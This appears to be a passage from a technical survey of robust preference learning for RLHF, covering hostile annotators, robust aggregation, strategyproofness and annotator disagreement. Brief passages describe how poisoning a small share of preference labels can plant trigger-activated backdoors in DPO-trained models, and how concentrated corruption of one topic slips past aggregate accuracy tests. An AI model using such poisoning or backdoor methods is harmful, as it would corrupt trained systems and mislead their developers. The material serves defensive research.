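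With six adversaries against the seven honest annotators, the median is still 1.6. With seven adversaries, it falls to −24.2, halfway between the two groups. No other method can do better without outside information, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) use symmetry to explain why in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. If half the data are fake, the fake half can look like the real half except for a shift. Suppose 50 annotators have gaps near 2.20 and 50 have gaps near −2.20. The data would be the same whichever group was honest, so no method can tell from the data alone which group that is.

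List-decodable learning has a weaker requirement. The method may return a short list of answers, as long as at least one is close to the truth. Here the list would be 2.20 and −2.20. The list has to be longer when only a small share α of the data is honest. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) explains that, when estimating a mean, the sample can then contain 1/α well-separated clusters, any of which could be the real one. If 20% of the data is honest, there can be five such clusters.

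A few trusted labels are enough to choose from the list. In the example, honest people choose A 90% of the time if the gap is 2.20 and 10% of the time if it is −2.20, so taking the majority of five trusted labels gives the right answer 99% of the time. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing among m answers takes on the order of log m trusted data points, so doubling the length of the list adds only a fixed number of points.

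The approach works because bad data either resemble the good data, and so do little harm, or differ enough to form a separate cluster. For estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues prove an error bound of order σ when most data are honest and of order σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, when most are not. Here σ measures the spread of the honest data and α is the fraction of data that are honest. With 10% honest data, σ/√α is about three times σ. Clustering needs more than one bit per item, though, because individual votes on a pair can only form two groups, A and B. An annotator's whole record can be distinctive enough to cluster.

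Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply the idea to crowdsourced ratings. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, but only a share α of the raters are reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager assigns items to raters at random, rates a few items personally, and proceeds as follows:

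1. Put the ratings in a table with one row per rater, most of it empty.
2. Estimate which items each rater would put at the top, while limiting how many distinct patterns the rows can contain.
3. Compare each row with the manager's own ratings.
4. Average the best-matching rows, up to the assumed number of reliable raters, and use the result to pick the items.

Reliable raters agree with each other, so their rows form one large cluster. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large, so a few ratings from the manager can identify the right one.

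Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the work per person doesn't grow with the number of raters, as long as the number of items grows no faster than the number of raters. Suppose a share α of the raters is reliable, and the goal is to select a share β of the items with an average quality within ε of the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the manager then has to rate about 1/(βε²) items and each rater about 1/(βα³ε⁴). For the top 10% of items, 30% reliable raters and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 1,000 items for the manager and 3.7 million for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary. The theorem shows that a reliable majority isn't essential, but it doesn't yet provide a practical method.

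It also defines "reliable" raters as those who broadly agree with the manager about which items are better. Honest raters with different tastes therefore count as unreliable, as do most raters if the manager's tastes are unusual.

### The regularised median

A median per output has a further weakness when there are far more outputs than people can judge. If only one person has judged an output and that person is hostile, the median is whatever they report. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore replace the requirement of an honest majority with a limit on each person's effect. Their regularised median of the reported scores x₁, x₂, … is the value of z that minimises

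z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + …

Each person pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. The first term pulls z back towards zero with a force of z/L. One person can therefore move the result by at most L, and F people by at most F × L. As L grows, the result approaches the ordinary median. The table applies this to the ten annotators above.

| Method | Seven honest people | With three adversaries | One adversary alone |
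|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −13.6 | −50 |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.85 | −50 |
| Regularised median, L = 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −1 |
| Regularised median, L = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The limit applies to honest people too. With L = 0.1, seven people who agree that the score should be about 2.0 can only raise it to 0.7, and reaching 2.0 takes 20 people. An output's score stays near zero when few people have judged it, even if all of them are right.

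Allouah and colleagues built a full voting method, Mehestan, which first puts everyone's scores on a common scale. They prove that it recovers preferences that all voters share if every item has at least

(8/L) × (largest score difference / smallest score difference)²

voters. With L = 0.1 and a ratio of 10, that is 8,000 voters per item. In simulations it needed far fewer. With 150 voters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 only slightly reduced accuracy when everyone was honest and improved it when some voters were malicious. But Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with such a limit can always recover the preferences of a mere majority when each person judges only some of the items.

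### Solidago and fake accounts

A limit on each person's influence is useless if one person can open a thousand accounts. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) combines the regularised median with trust scores. The system runs on Tournesol, a website where volunteers choose which of two YouTube videos they would recommend more widely. By the paper's 2024 revision, over 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos, so the average video appeared in about 11 comparisons.

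Solidago uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model to fit scores to each user's comparisons, then puts all users' scores on a common scale and combines them for each video. A user gets full trust if they have an email address from an institution that doesn't hand out addresses freely, and trusted users can vouch for others. Removing all of one user's vouches changes the total trust in the system by at most four times that user's own trust.

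Tournesol gives accounts without any trust some voting power, but caps their combined power on each video at two votes plus 10% of the total trust of the users who compared it. If ten fully trusted users have compared a video, untrusted accounts get at most three votes between them, however many there are. With Tournesol's setting of L = 0.1, they can move the video's score by at most 0.3.

Tournesol then gives up some of this protection to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good over videos that divide people. It combines scores with a regularised 20th percentile instead of a median, so a vote to lower the score has four times the force of a vote to raise it. (The printed formula reverses the two forces, which would give the 80th percentile.) A hostile minority can therefore lower a video's score much more easily than raise it. If we treat the ten annotators' estimates as exact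 scores with full voting rights, the regularised 20th percentile is 0.175 for the seven honest annotators and falls to −0.125 when the three adversaries are added. The regularised median would have stayed at 0.4.

In simulations, the correlation between Solidago's scores and the true scores rose with the share of trustworthy users. When most users were trustworthy, a larger L was more accurate. Hoang and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between resilience and accuracy. A developer has to choose L without knowing how many users are hostile.

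### When sincere people exaggerate

A learning method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they prefer by giving labels that misrepresent their preferences, whatever the other annotators do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from diverse annotators are not strategyproof.

In one of their examples, the first annotator values only one feature, which we can call detail, and the second values only another, warmth. Output A has half a unit of each, and output B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The two annotators' combined reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a method that maximises total reward chooses A. If the first annotator instead labels as if they disliked warmth as much as they like detail, warmth cancels out of the total and the method chooses B. The first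 annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

One strategic annotator can also ruin the result for nearly everyone. In the proof, that person claims a strong preference for a feature that nobody values, and the method then chooses an output worth almost nothing to anyone. This is a worst case, not a typical one, because the other annotators' real preferences are so weak that the single false claim outweighs all of them together.

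Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which any strategyproof rule without randomness that can choose among three or more outcomes must always follow one fixed voter. Suppose there are ten annotators and the rule follows the first, who gives A a reward of 1 and B slightly less. The other nine give B a reward of 1 and A nothing. The rule chooses A, for a total reward of 1, although B would give nearly 10. If the annotators mostly agreed, following one of them would lose little reward.

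The paper's method, the pessimistic median, avoids this result by restricting the problem. It fits reward coefficients to each annotator by maximum likelihood and builds a confidence region around each fit. It then considers the set of coefficient-wise medians that these regions allow and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set.

The method assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, and that each annotator's comparisons cover the outputs of every possible policy. This broad coverage is needed because an annotator's lie could lead to any policy, whereas ordinary guarantees only require coverage of the best policy's outputs.

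Most of the incentive to lie disappears when the features are independent, because the best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum if the median coefficient is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. An annotator who likes a feature can do no better than report a positive coefficient, and claiming a larger one changes nothing. Real features are rarely so independent. A language model usually can't make its answers both shorter and more detailed, and the example with detail and warmth had only two possible outputs.

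Because the coefficients are estimates, a small incentive to lie remains. It is at most of order √(d/n) for d features and n labels per annotator, multiplied by a factor for poor coverage. The loss of average reward is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also has a coverage factor. With ten features, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes 1,000 annotators, and bringing the second down to 0.1 then takes a billion labels from each of them. These are upper limits without their constants, and the true requirement may be far lower.

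The first term also assumes that the median coefficient approaches the average as annotators are added. This assumption fails when preferences are skewed. If 60% of annotators give a feature a coefficient of 1 and 40% give it −2, the average is −0.2 and the median is 1, however many people take part. The policy then maximises a feature that lowers average reward. Accounting for the strength of the minority's objections would give people a reason to exaggerate them.

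### Concentrated corruption

A small share of hostile labels can reverse the learned preference on a whole topic if they are concentrated there. Suppose 500 of a dataset's 100,000 labels (0.5%) are hostile, and one topic has 400 honest comparisons, which favour the better kind of answer 90% of the time. If the hostile labels are spread evenly across the dataset, about two fall on this topic, and the fitted log-odds gap between the better and worse kinds of answer shrinks only from 2.20 to 2.15. If all 500 fall on this topic, the better kind wins 360 times and loses 540 times, for a gap of −0.41. Even 321 hostile labels would have been enough to reverse the preference.

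The strong contamination model includes this attack, so guarantees proved under that model still hold, but they bound the overall error rather than the error on each topic. Mandal and colleagues' tightest guarantee for a trained policy also requires data that cover all policies evenly, so it does not apply when some topics are neglected.

Methods that treat the dataset as a whole may not help either. Because the honest votes for the better answer are now in the minority, trimming removes them first, as it did with the fluent error. Reliability estimates can also fail, since an annotator who labels 100 comparisons on the targeted topic falsely and 900 others correctly has an overall accuracy of 90%.

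Counting people instead of labels helps if the topic has more honest annotators than hostile ones. If five accounts gave the 500 hostile labels and 40 people gave the 400 honest ones, the median of the 45 estimates lies within the range of the honest estimates. With only four honest people, the five accounts control the median, although a regularised median with L = 0.1 would still limit their combined effect to 0.5.

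Random assignment prevents a small group of annotators from supplying a large share of the labels on one topic. If the developer assigns prompts to annotators at random, those who supply 0.5% of all labels also supply about 0.5% of the labels on each topic. This isn't possible on a public website where users write their own prompts, or with a vendor that sends all medical questions to the same small team.

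### Poisoned datasets and fragile rankings

Published attacks on preference data need far fewer bad labels than most robustness tests use. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety-related features inside reward models, cites two results from 2024. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to give models trained with DPO a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Wu and colleagues manipulated the learned model and got past conventional defences by flipping 0.3% of the labels.

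Ordinary testing may not reveal such an attack. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested reward models trained on data altered to favour or disfavour particular entities, and found them about as accurate as clean models on clean preference pairs. The example above shows why, since a topic that makes up 0.4% of the test comparisons can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, even if the model gets all of them wrong.

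Robust training methods are usually tested differently. *TPO* (2026) compares its own method with robust DPO and Dr. DPO after reversing 10% to 40% of the training pairs, chosen either at random or by their margin. It reports average accuracy for both attacks, which could hide an attack that succeeded on one topic. It also tunes every method on clean validation data, which a developer under attack may not have. For robust DPO, it tries assumed flip rates of at most 20%, even when 40% of pairs are reversed. A good result with 40% random flips is little evidence that a method can withstand an attacker who carefully chooses 0.3% of the labels to corrupt.

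Public rankings of models can be more fragile still. On Chatbot Arena, as described earlier, deleting 0.003% of the votes changed the leader, although no attacker was involved. Limiting each person's influence would help against someone who votes thousands of times, but not when the leaders are nearly tied. If one person can move each score by up to L, they can reverse any lead smaller than 2L by lowering the leader and raising the runner-up. A site can reduce L, but then it needs more honest voters to separate the models.

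## Whether a suspect label is an error or an honest disagreement

Defences against hostile annotators also act on honest people who disagree with the majority. Trimming, redescending losses and reliability weights all respond to how strongly a label contradicts the fitted rewards or the other annotators, and a sincere minority can contradict them as strongly as a saboteur. A surprising label can have four causes:

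- a slip, where the annotator preferred A but recorded B after misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button;
- a close call, where the annotator hardly cared and might choose differently tomorrow;
- a different standard or taste, where the annotator firmly prefers B;
- bad faith, where the annotator deliberately records a false preference.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. A saboteur's labels fit neither scheme well, because they are systematic but unwanted.

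### What evidence would distinguish them

One label on its own looks the same in all four cases, but further questions should get different answers.

| Cause | The same person labels again | Other people label it | The annotator's written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually switches | Most choose the other answer | Often supports the other answer |
| Close call | May switch | Split | Weak, or finds merit in both |
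| Different standard or taste | Repeats the choice | Most may disagree, but the same people dissent on similar comparisons | Names a standard that others don't share |
| Bad faith | Repeats the choice | Most disagree, except colluders | False, but possibly convincing |

Nothing here reliably separates a sincere taste from a consistent lie. Limits on each person's influence restrict both.

Repeat labels also fail to reveal differences in how people understand the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three can answer consistently while judging different things. Written reasons or interviews would reveal this, and the remedy is to make the question clearer.

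Expert review can settle whether an answer contains a factual error, but it may not settle questions of value. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts disagreed when judging AI safety, and described their disagreement as "framework-based and normative". If a developer asks one such expert to correct the labels, the corrected labels will reflect that expert's framework.

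### How often annotators agree

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced Anthropic's dialogue data, compared crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic researchers. Anthropic hadn't selected workers by agreement, and it called the agreement rate poor compared with similar projects. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. This suggests some of them weighed the two qualities differently, although the separate questions may have been easier.

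Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 comparisons that the public release had left out because annotators disagreed too much. They counted a comparison as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) collected ratings rather than comparisons from 468 people, with about five ratings for each of 900 AI answers.

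| Data | Who was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% agreement |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Crowdworkers | 61.65% agreement |
| *Safe RLHF*, separate judgements | Crowdworkers | 69.00% agreement on helpfulness, 66.53% on safety |
| MultiPref | Four annotators per comparison | 39% of comparisons divided, kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators, each scoring both answers from 1 to 5 | 24% of comparisons divided, kappa 0.389 |
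| *HumanAgencyBench* | Each person and the average of the others | Alpha 0.320 |

Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages. The share of divided comparisons also depends on how many people label each one. If every annotator has a 90% chance of choosing A, four annotators will be divided 34% of the time, so MultiPref's 39% could arise without any lasting difference in taste.

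In *HumanAgencyBench*, the language model o3 matched the average human score better than individual people matched the average of the others, with an alpha of 0.583. That doesn't mean the people were wrong, because a judge whose views are close to the average will match it better than someone with strong preferences.

### Why 75% agreement does not mean 25% errors

Suppose two annotators label the same comparisons and agree on 75% of them. Each row below produces that rate.

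| What happens | Share of labels a person would repeat | Share of labels that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, and each label has a 14.6% chance of a slip | 75% | 14.6% |
| Everyone prefers A on half the comparisons and chooses at random on the rest | 75% | 0% |
| 85.4% of people firmly prefer A and 14.6% firmly prefer B | 100% | 0% |
| One annotator is always right and the other is wrong 25% of the time | 100% for the first, 62.5% for the second | 12.5% |

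The first row assumes that annotators err independently, so 2 × 0.75 − 1 = (1 − 2q)², where q is each annotator's chance of error. The error rate would be 25% only if one annotator's labels were treated as the truth. Errors can also be more common than disagreement suggests, because two people who overlook the same factual mistake agree with each other.

Comparing how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other separates lasting differences between people from wavering by individuals. For randomly chosen people, the rate of self-agreement exceeds the rate of agreement between people by twice the variance, across people, of the probability of choosing A. The gap is zero if everyone has the same probability of choosing A, and 25 points in the third row, where everyone is certain but tastes differ. Measuring it requires putting the same comparisons to several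 people, and to the same person more than once.

The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers in Anthropic's data could likewise reflect errors or honest disagreement. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the crowdworkers' labels would be wrong. If both groups made mistakes equally often, about 24.5% of labels would be wrong. If nobody made mistakes but opinion split 75–25 on every comparison, two people would agree 62.5% of the time.

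### How often people agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested repeat labels directly. People compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and one of the answers drew on personal information about them. They were asked which answer they would rather receive, so no outsider could overrule them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

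When the same people compared the answers again, they made the same choice 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Close calls would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The count also seems to treat a tie the second time as a changed answer, so people may have reversed their choice less than 32% of the time.

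Self-agreement limits how well any model can predict the labels. If a person picks their usual answer with probability p each time, two of their labels for the same item match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. At that rate, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would still miss about one label in five, even if nobody lied or misclicked.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked for repeats in two existing datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which covers conversations with AI systems, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 35.7%. But only three of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs meant the same thing, so some of those differences were appropriate. On those three pairs, 29.2% of the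 repeated ratings differed by more than 15 points.

The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt and answer were identical. They attributed 57% to people who had no real preference, such as the annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% involved answers that people could reasonably judge in more than one way, such as a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Only 9% looked like confusion or careless reading. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators.

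Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result as well as its precision. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A consistency filter therefore favours strict annotators, whether or not they judge more carefully.

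### Reasons for disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided comparisons and assigned each one or more causes. Differences in length were the most common, present in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% respectively, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. MultiPref also had many disputes over refusals, including 20% of cases in which both answers refused in different ways. Factual errors or broken text contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, where annotators either missed them or disagreed about how much they mattered.

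One analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotator error. Its evidence shows only that the answers differed in ways people could have disagreed about, such as length. Annotators with no settled view on length would produce the same pattern of disagreement. Having the same annotators label the same comparisons again would distinguish the two explanations. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. These cases are harder to explain as indifference, although they could also include mistakes.

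### Two estimates for the same data

R3M marks 1.2% of Anthropic's dialogue data as outliers, and Hölder-DPO estimates that 25% of it is contaminated, but the two methods define a bad label differently.

R3M gives a comparison a nonzero shift only if the fitted model assigns its label a probability below 1 − λ. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 on the dialogue data, so a label counted as an outlier only if its probability was below 25%, 20% or 15%. They chose among these settings by performance, and no setting corresponds to a known error rate. For the summary data, where R3M marked 10.8% of comparisons as outliers, they also tried 0.65, which raises the cutoff to 35%. If the chosen settings differed between the two datasets, the shares marked as outliers don't show which dataset is noisier.

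Hölder-DPO has no cutoff, and its estimate of label errors also includes honest dissent, counting more of it as the model becomes more confident. The next table applies both methods to honest votes that contain no errors and split in the same proportion on every comparison.

| Honest split | R3M, λ = 0.75 | R3M, λ = 0.85 | Hölder-DPO, true reward gaps | Hölder-DPO, fully confident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
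| 75–25 | 0% | 0% | 14.6% | 25% |
| 80–20 | 20% | 0% | 14.0% | 20% |
| 90–10 | 10% | 10% | 8.8% | 10% |

The 75–25 row comes close to all the published figures for Anthropic's data. It gives 62.5% agreement between people, up to 25% contamination under Hölder-DPO and no outliers under R3M. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so this match doesn't establish that the data are free of errors. Unanimous preferences with 25% random flips would produce the same numbers.

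Training also affects both figures. A DPO model starts by giving every label a probability of 50%. At that point, R3M marks no labels at these settings and Hölder-DPO estimates zero contamination. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one pass over the data, while Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2 for three. Changing Hölder-DPO's tuning constant also nearly doubled its estimate in the film-review test.

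In some of the comparisons that Fujisawa and colleagues removed, annotators appear to have applied a different standard rather than flipped the label. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among another person's things, and the annotator chose a vaguer answer over one with more practical advice. Fujisawa and colleagues call this a label flip because the rejected answer is more helpful, but an annotator trying to avoid harm would have made the same choice on purpose.

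Whether a suspect label is an error depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. If annotators extend the developer's own judgement, a sincere label that departs from the developer's standard is wrong. If they provide evidence about what is helpful or harmful, the label may be mistaken but still counts as evidence. If they have authority over how the system should behave, their sincere preference can't be mistaken, but they can still enter the wrong label by accident. The paper places Anthropic's 2022 project under evidence and quotes its developers as saying that they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Treating every unusual interpretation as an error would hold those workers to a rule they were never given.

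### A sincere minority

Suppose 85 of 100 people prefer A and 15 sincerely prefer B. Maximum likelihood gives a reward gap of ln(85/15) = 1.73. Trimming 15% of the labels removes every vote for B, so all the remaining labels favor A and the estimated gap becomes infinite.

Reliability weights can be even worse for the minority. If the same 15 people dissent on most comparisons, Crowd-BT may estimate their accuracy as close to zero and count their votes for B as evidence for A.

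The case for discarding the 15 votes rests on five premises, and each is open to challenge.

1. Every comparison has one correct answer. This is plausible for arithmetic, or when an assistant books the wrong time. It fails when a prompt has two reasonable readings. Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model in Zhang and colleagues' examples described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt.
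2. The majority, or the fitted reward, identifies the correct answer. This works when errors are independent and most people do better than chance, but not when a misconception is widespread.
3. A label that strongly contradicts the fit is probably a slip. That depends on how common slips are compared with honest dissent. With a 2% slip rate, the 85–15 pair yields 16.4 votes for B on average, of which only 1.7 are slips. Discarding them all removes about nine honest votes for every mistake.
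4. Discarding such labels improves the trained model. Cleaning did raise win rates in Fujisawa and colleagues' experiment, but a single language model judged the answers, and a loss to people with other standards might not show up. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language-model judge matched users' clear preferences in only 59.6% of comparisons, and automatic judges favoured personalised answers more often than the users did.
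5. The model has to give one answer, so the minority's votes make no difference. A system that always picks the higher-scoring answer would indeed pick A either way. But training also trades this gap off against other rewards, and a record of disagreement can tell the developer that the model should ask what the user wants.

The argument is strong where mistakes are common and a fact settles the matter. On questions of taste, the first premise already fails.

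### One reward, several rewards or a distribution

The standard model assumes one true reward and treats disagreement as noise around it. This lets the developer pool everyone's labels and avoids treating an accidental label as a point of view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* includes a caution for critics of this model that a reward model personalised to someone who answered at random has no preference to learn. But the paper also expresses doubt that richer noise models solve the problem, because a response with no preference behind it needs a different remedy from one that depends on the wording.

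A Bradley-Terry fit to pooled votes from people with different rankings orders outputs by total wins, provided every pair of outputs gets equally many votes. This is because each output's expected number of wins must equal its actual number at the maximum of the likelihood, and a higher reward always means more expected wins. Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, a voting rule that can place one output above another that the majority prefers.

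Suppose 60% of people rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 70% on average, from 40% against A and 100% against C. With equal numbers of votes per pair, the pooled fit ranks outputs by their average win rate, so it puts B first, about 0.3 above A. Without C in the data, A would come first. The learned reward therefore depends on which outputs the developer chose to compare, even if nobody makes a mistake. With unequal numbers of votes per pair, the fit may not exactly follow the average win rates, but it still depends on the choice of comparisons.

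Another approach is to fit a separate reward to each group of users. Kim and colleagues train robots from users' good-or-bad labels. They first learn a shared representation of movements without using the labels, then alternate between assigning each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels and refitting each group's reward. Each user's labels also count slightly toward the other groups' rewards, so that a group with few members doesn't overfit. In simulated walking tasks with noisy labels, this method did better on three measures of users' overall welfare than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user. The developer sets the number of groups, so a small minority may end up inside a larger group.

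Once groups have separate rewards, someone must decide how to combine them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, among the group-aware approaches. Its name suggests a max-min objective, which maximises the reward of whichever group does worst. Suppose A is worth 1 to the 85 people and nothing to the 15, B is the reverse, and a compromise C is worth 0.7 to everyone. A has the highest average reward, at 0.85, but a max-min objective would select C because A and B each give one group nothing.

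This protects a sincere minority, but it conflicts with the aims of robust statistics. If the 15 people are colluding saboteurs, the same objective lets them replace A with C. A trimming method would delete the same small group that a worst-group objective protects, and the labels alone are not enough to determine whether that group is sincere.

Distributional reward models postpone the choice by giving each output a range of rewards instead of one number. A wide range can indicate that people disagree about the output. Zhang and colleagues built such models because ordinary ones hid the disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a standard model trained on combined scores predicted a difference of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators agreed on which was better, and still predicted 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Their distributional models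 identified divided comparisons better, improving AUROC by 0.16, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

A range of rewards still doesn't determine which answer the model should give. *Hidden Consensus* makes this objection to diversity-aware methods in general, which can reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

### What injected flips can and cannot test

Most experiments on robust preference learning reverse some labels at random and check whether the method recovers. Because researchers know which labels they reversed, they can measure how quickly performance falls, compare methods under identical conditions and catch mistakes in the code. Random reversals imitate accidental slips well.

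Random label flips imitate natural disagreement poorly. They are scattered across people and topics, so deleting them removes no one's point of view, whereas sincere dissent tends to come from the same people on the same kinds of question. A method can pass every test that uses random flips and still remove a minority's point of view, because those tests include no minority.

The original labels already contain disagreement before any are flipped. If honest votes in a dataset split 75–25, reversing 40% of them at random leaves 55% for the majority answer, compared with 60% if everyone had agreed. A test with 40% added noise is therefore harder on a dataset with more disagreement, and the baseline run with no added flips still contains the original disagreement.

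Detection scores have the same problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels already contradict the majority, and researchers reverse 200 labels at random. On average, 180 of the reversals turn agreement into dissent and 20 do the opposite. A filter that removes all 260 dissenting labels finds 90% of the reversed labels, and 69% of the labels it removes were reversed. The other 80 count as false alarms. The score would be the same whether those 80 were annotators' own mistakes, which the filter was right to remove, or sincere preferences, which it should have kept.

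A more informative test would group labels by annotator. Researchers could give a fixed 15% of simulated annotators a consistent preference on one topic, add random slips to everyone's labels, and score the trained model separately for the majority and the minority. Kim and colleagues' simulations partly do this by combining users of different tastes with injected noise. With real annotators, researchers could ask people to relabel their own flagged comparisons, mixed with unflagged ones, without seeing their earlier choices. If the filter mainly catches slips, annotators should usually reverse the labels it flagged.

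## What can be guaranteed for the learned reward and policy

A mathematical guarantee must hold for every pattern of error that its contamination model allows, whereas tests with injected flips cover only the patterns that researchers try. The guarantee therefore has to include the worst case, where some error is unavoidable.

### An error that more data can't remove

Suppose A wins 90% of an unlimited number of comparisons with B, and five of every 100 records may come from an arbitrary source, as in Huber's model. If all five are votes for A, the other 95 votes split 85–10, which gives a true share of 0.895 and a gap of ln 8.5 = 2.14. If all five are votes for B, the other 95 split 90–5, which gives a true share of 0.947 and a gap of ln 18 = 2.89. The recorded data look the same in both cases and in every case between them.

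Any single estimate of the gap is wrong by at least 0.38, half the width of the range, in at least one of the two extreme cases. Only the midpoint, 2.52, keeps the worst-case error that low. Maximum likelihood returns 2.20 and may be wrong by 0.69. A better estimator can therefore nearly halve the worst-case error but can't remove it. A strong adversary, who chooses which votes to replace, widens the range of true shares to 85–95% and the range of gaps to 1.73–2.94.

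The next table repeats the calculation for other shares, again with 5% Huber contamination.

| Observed share preferring A | Possible true shares | Possible true gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.4% to 52.6% | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| 60% | 57.9% to 63.2% | 0.32 to 0.54 |
| 90% | 89.5% to 94.7% | 2.14 to 2.89 |
| 94% | 93.7% to 98.9% | 2.70 to 4.54 |
| 99% | 98.9% to 100% | 4.54 to unlimited |

The range of possible true shares is about five percentage points wide until its upper end reaches 100%, but the matching range of reward gaps widens quickly as the share nears 100%, because the logistic curve flattens. One percentage point of share corresponds to 0.04 units of reward at 50%, 0.11 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. The size of the gap is therefore least certain for lopsided pairs. When the observed share is between 47.5% and 52.5%, even the order is uncertain, because either answer could be better.

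Random flips at a known rate leave no such range. If the analyst knows that 5% of labels flipped at random, an observed share of 90% implies a true share of 94.4% and a gap of 2.83. The standard error of that gap falls from about 0.06 with 10,000 votes to 0.006 with a million, whereas the range under Huber contamination stays 0.75 wide.

### What an error bound measures

Many theorems bound the error of the learned reward, weighted by the covariance of the data. This weighted error is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps over the recorded comparisons, so errors on rare kinds of comparison add little to it.

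Suppose 2% of the comparisons concern medicine, and honest annotators prefer cautious medical answers to confident ones either 75% or 25% of the time. An adversary can produce an even split in both cases by changing a quarter of the medical labels, or 0.5% of the dataset. The true reward gap is 1.10 in one case and −1.10 in the other, so any estimate is wrong by at least 1.10 in one of them. Averaged over the whole dataset as a root mean square, that error is only 1.10 × √0.02 = 0.16.

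An adversary who controls a share ε of the records can do this to a topic that makes up a share 4ε of the data. The weighted error is then 1.10 × √(4ε) = 2.2√ε. So no method can guarantee a weighted error below the order of √ε without an assumption that rules out rare topics.

One such assumption is uniform coverage, which requires the recorded pairs to differ in every direction of the feature space, with a mean squared difference of at least ξ. Under this assumption, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) prove in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that ordinary maximum likelihood has an error proportional to ε, provided the adversary changes only labels and each comparison's feature difference has length at most 1.

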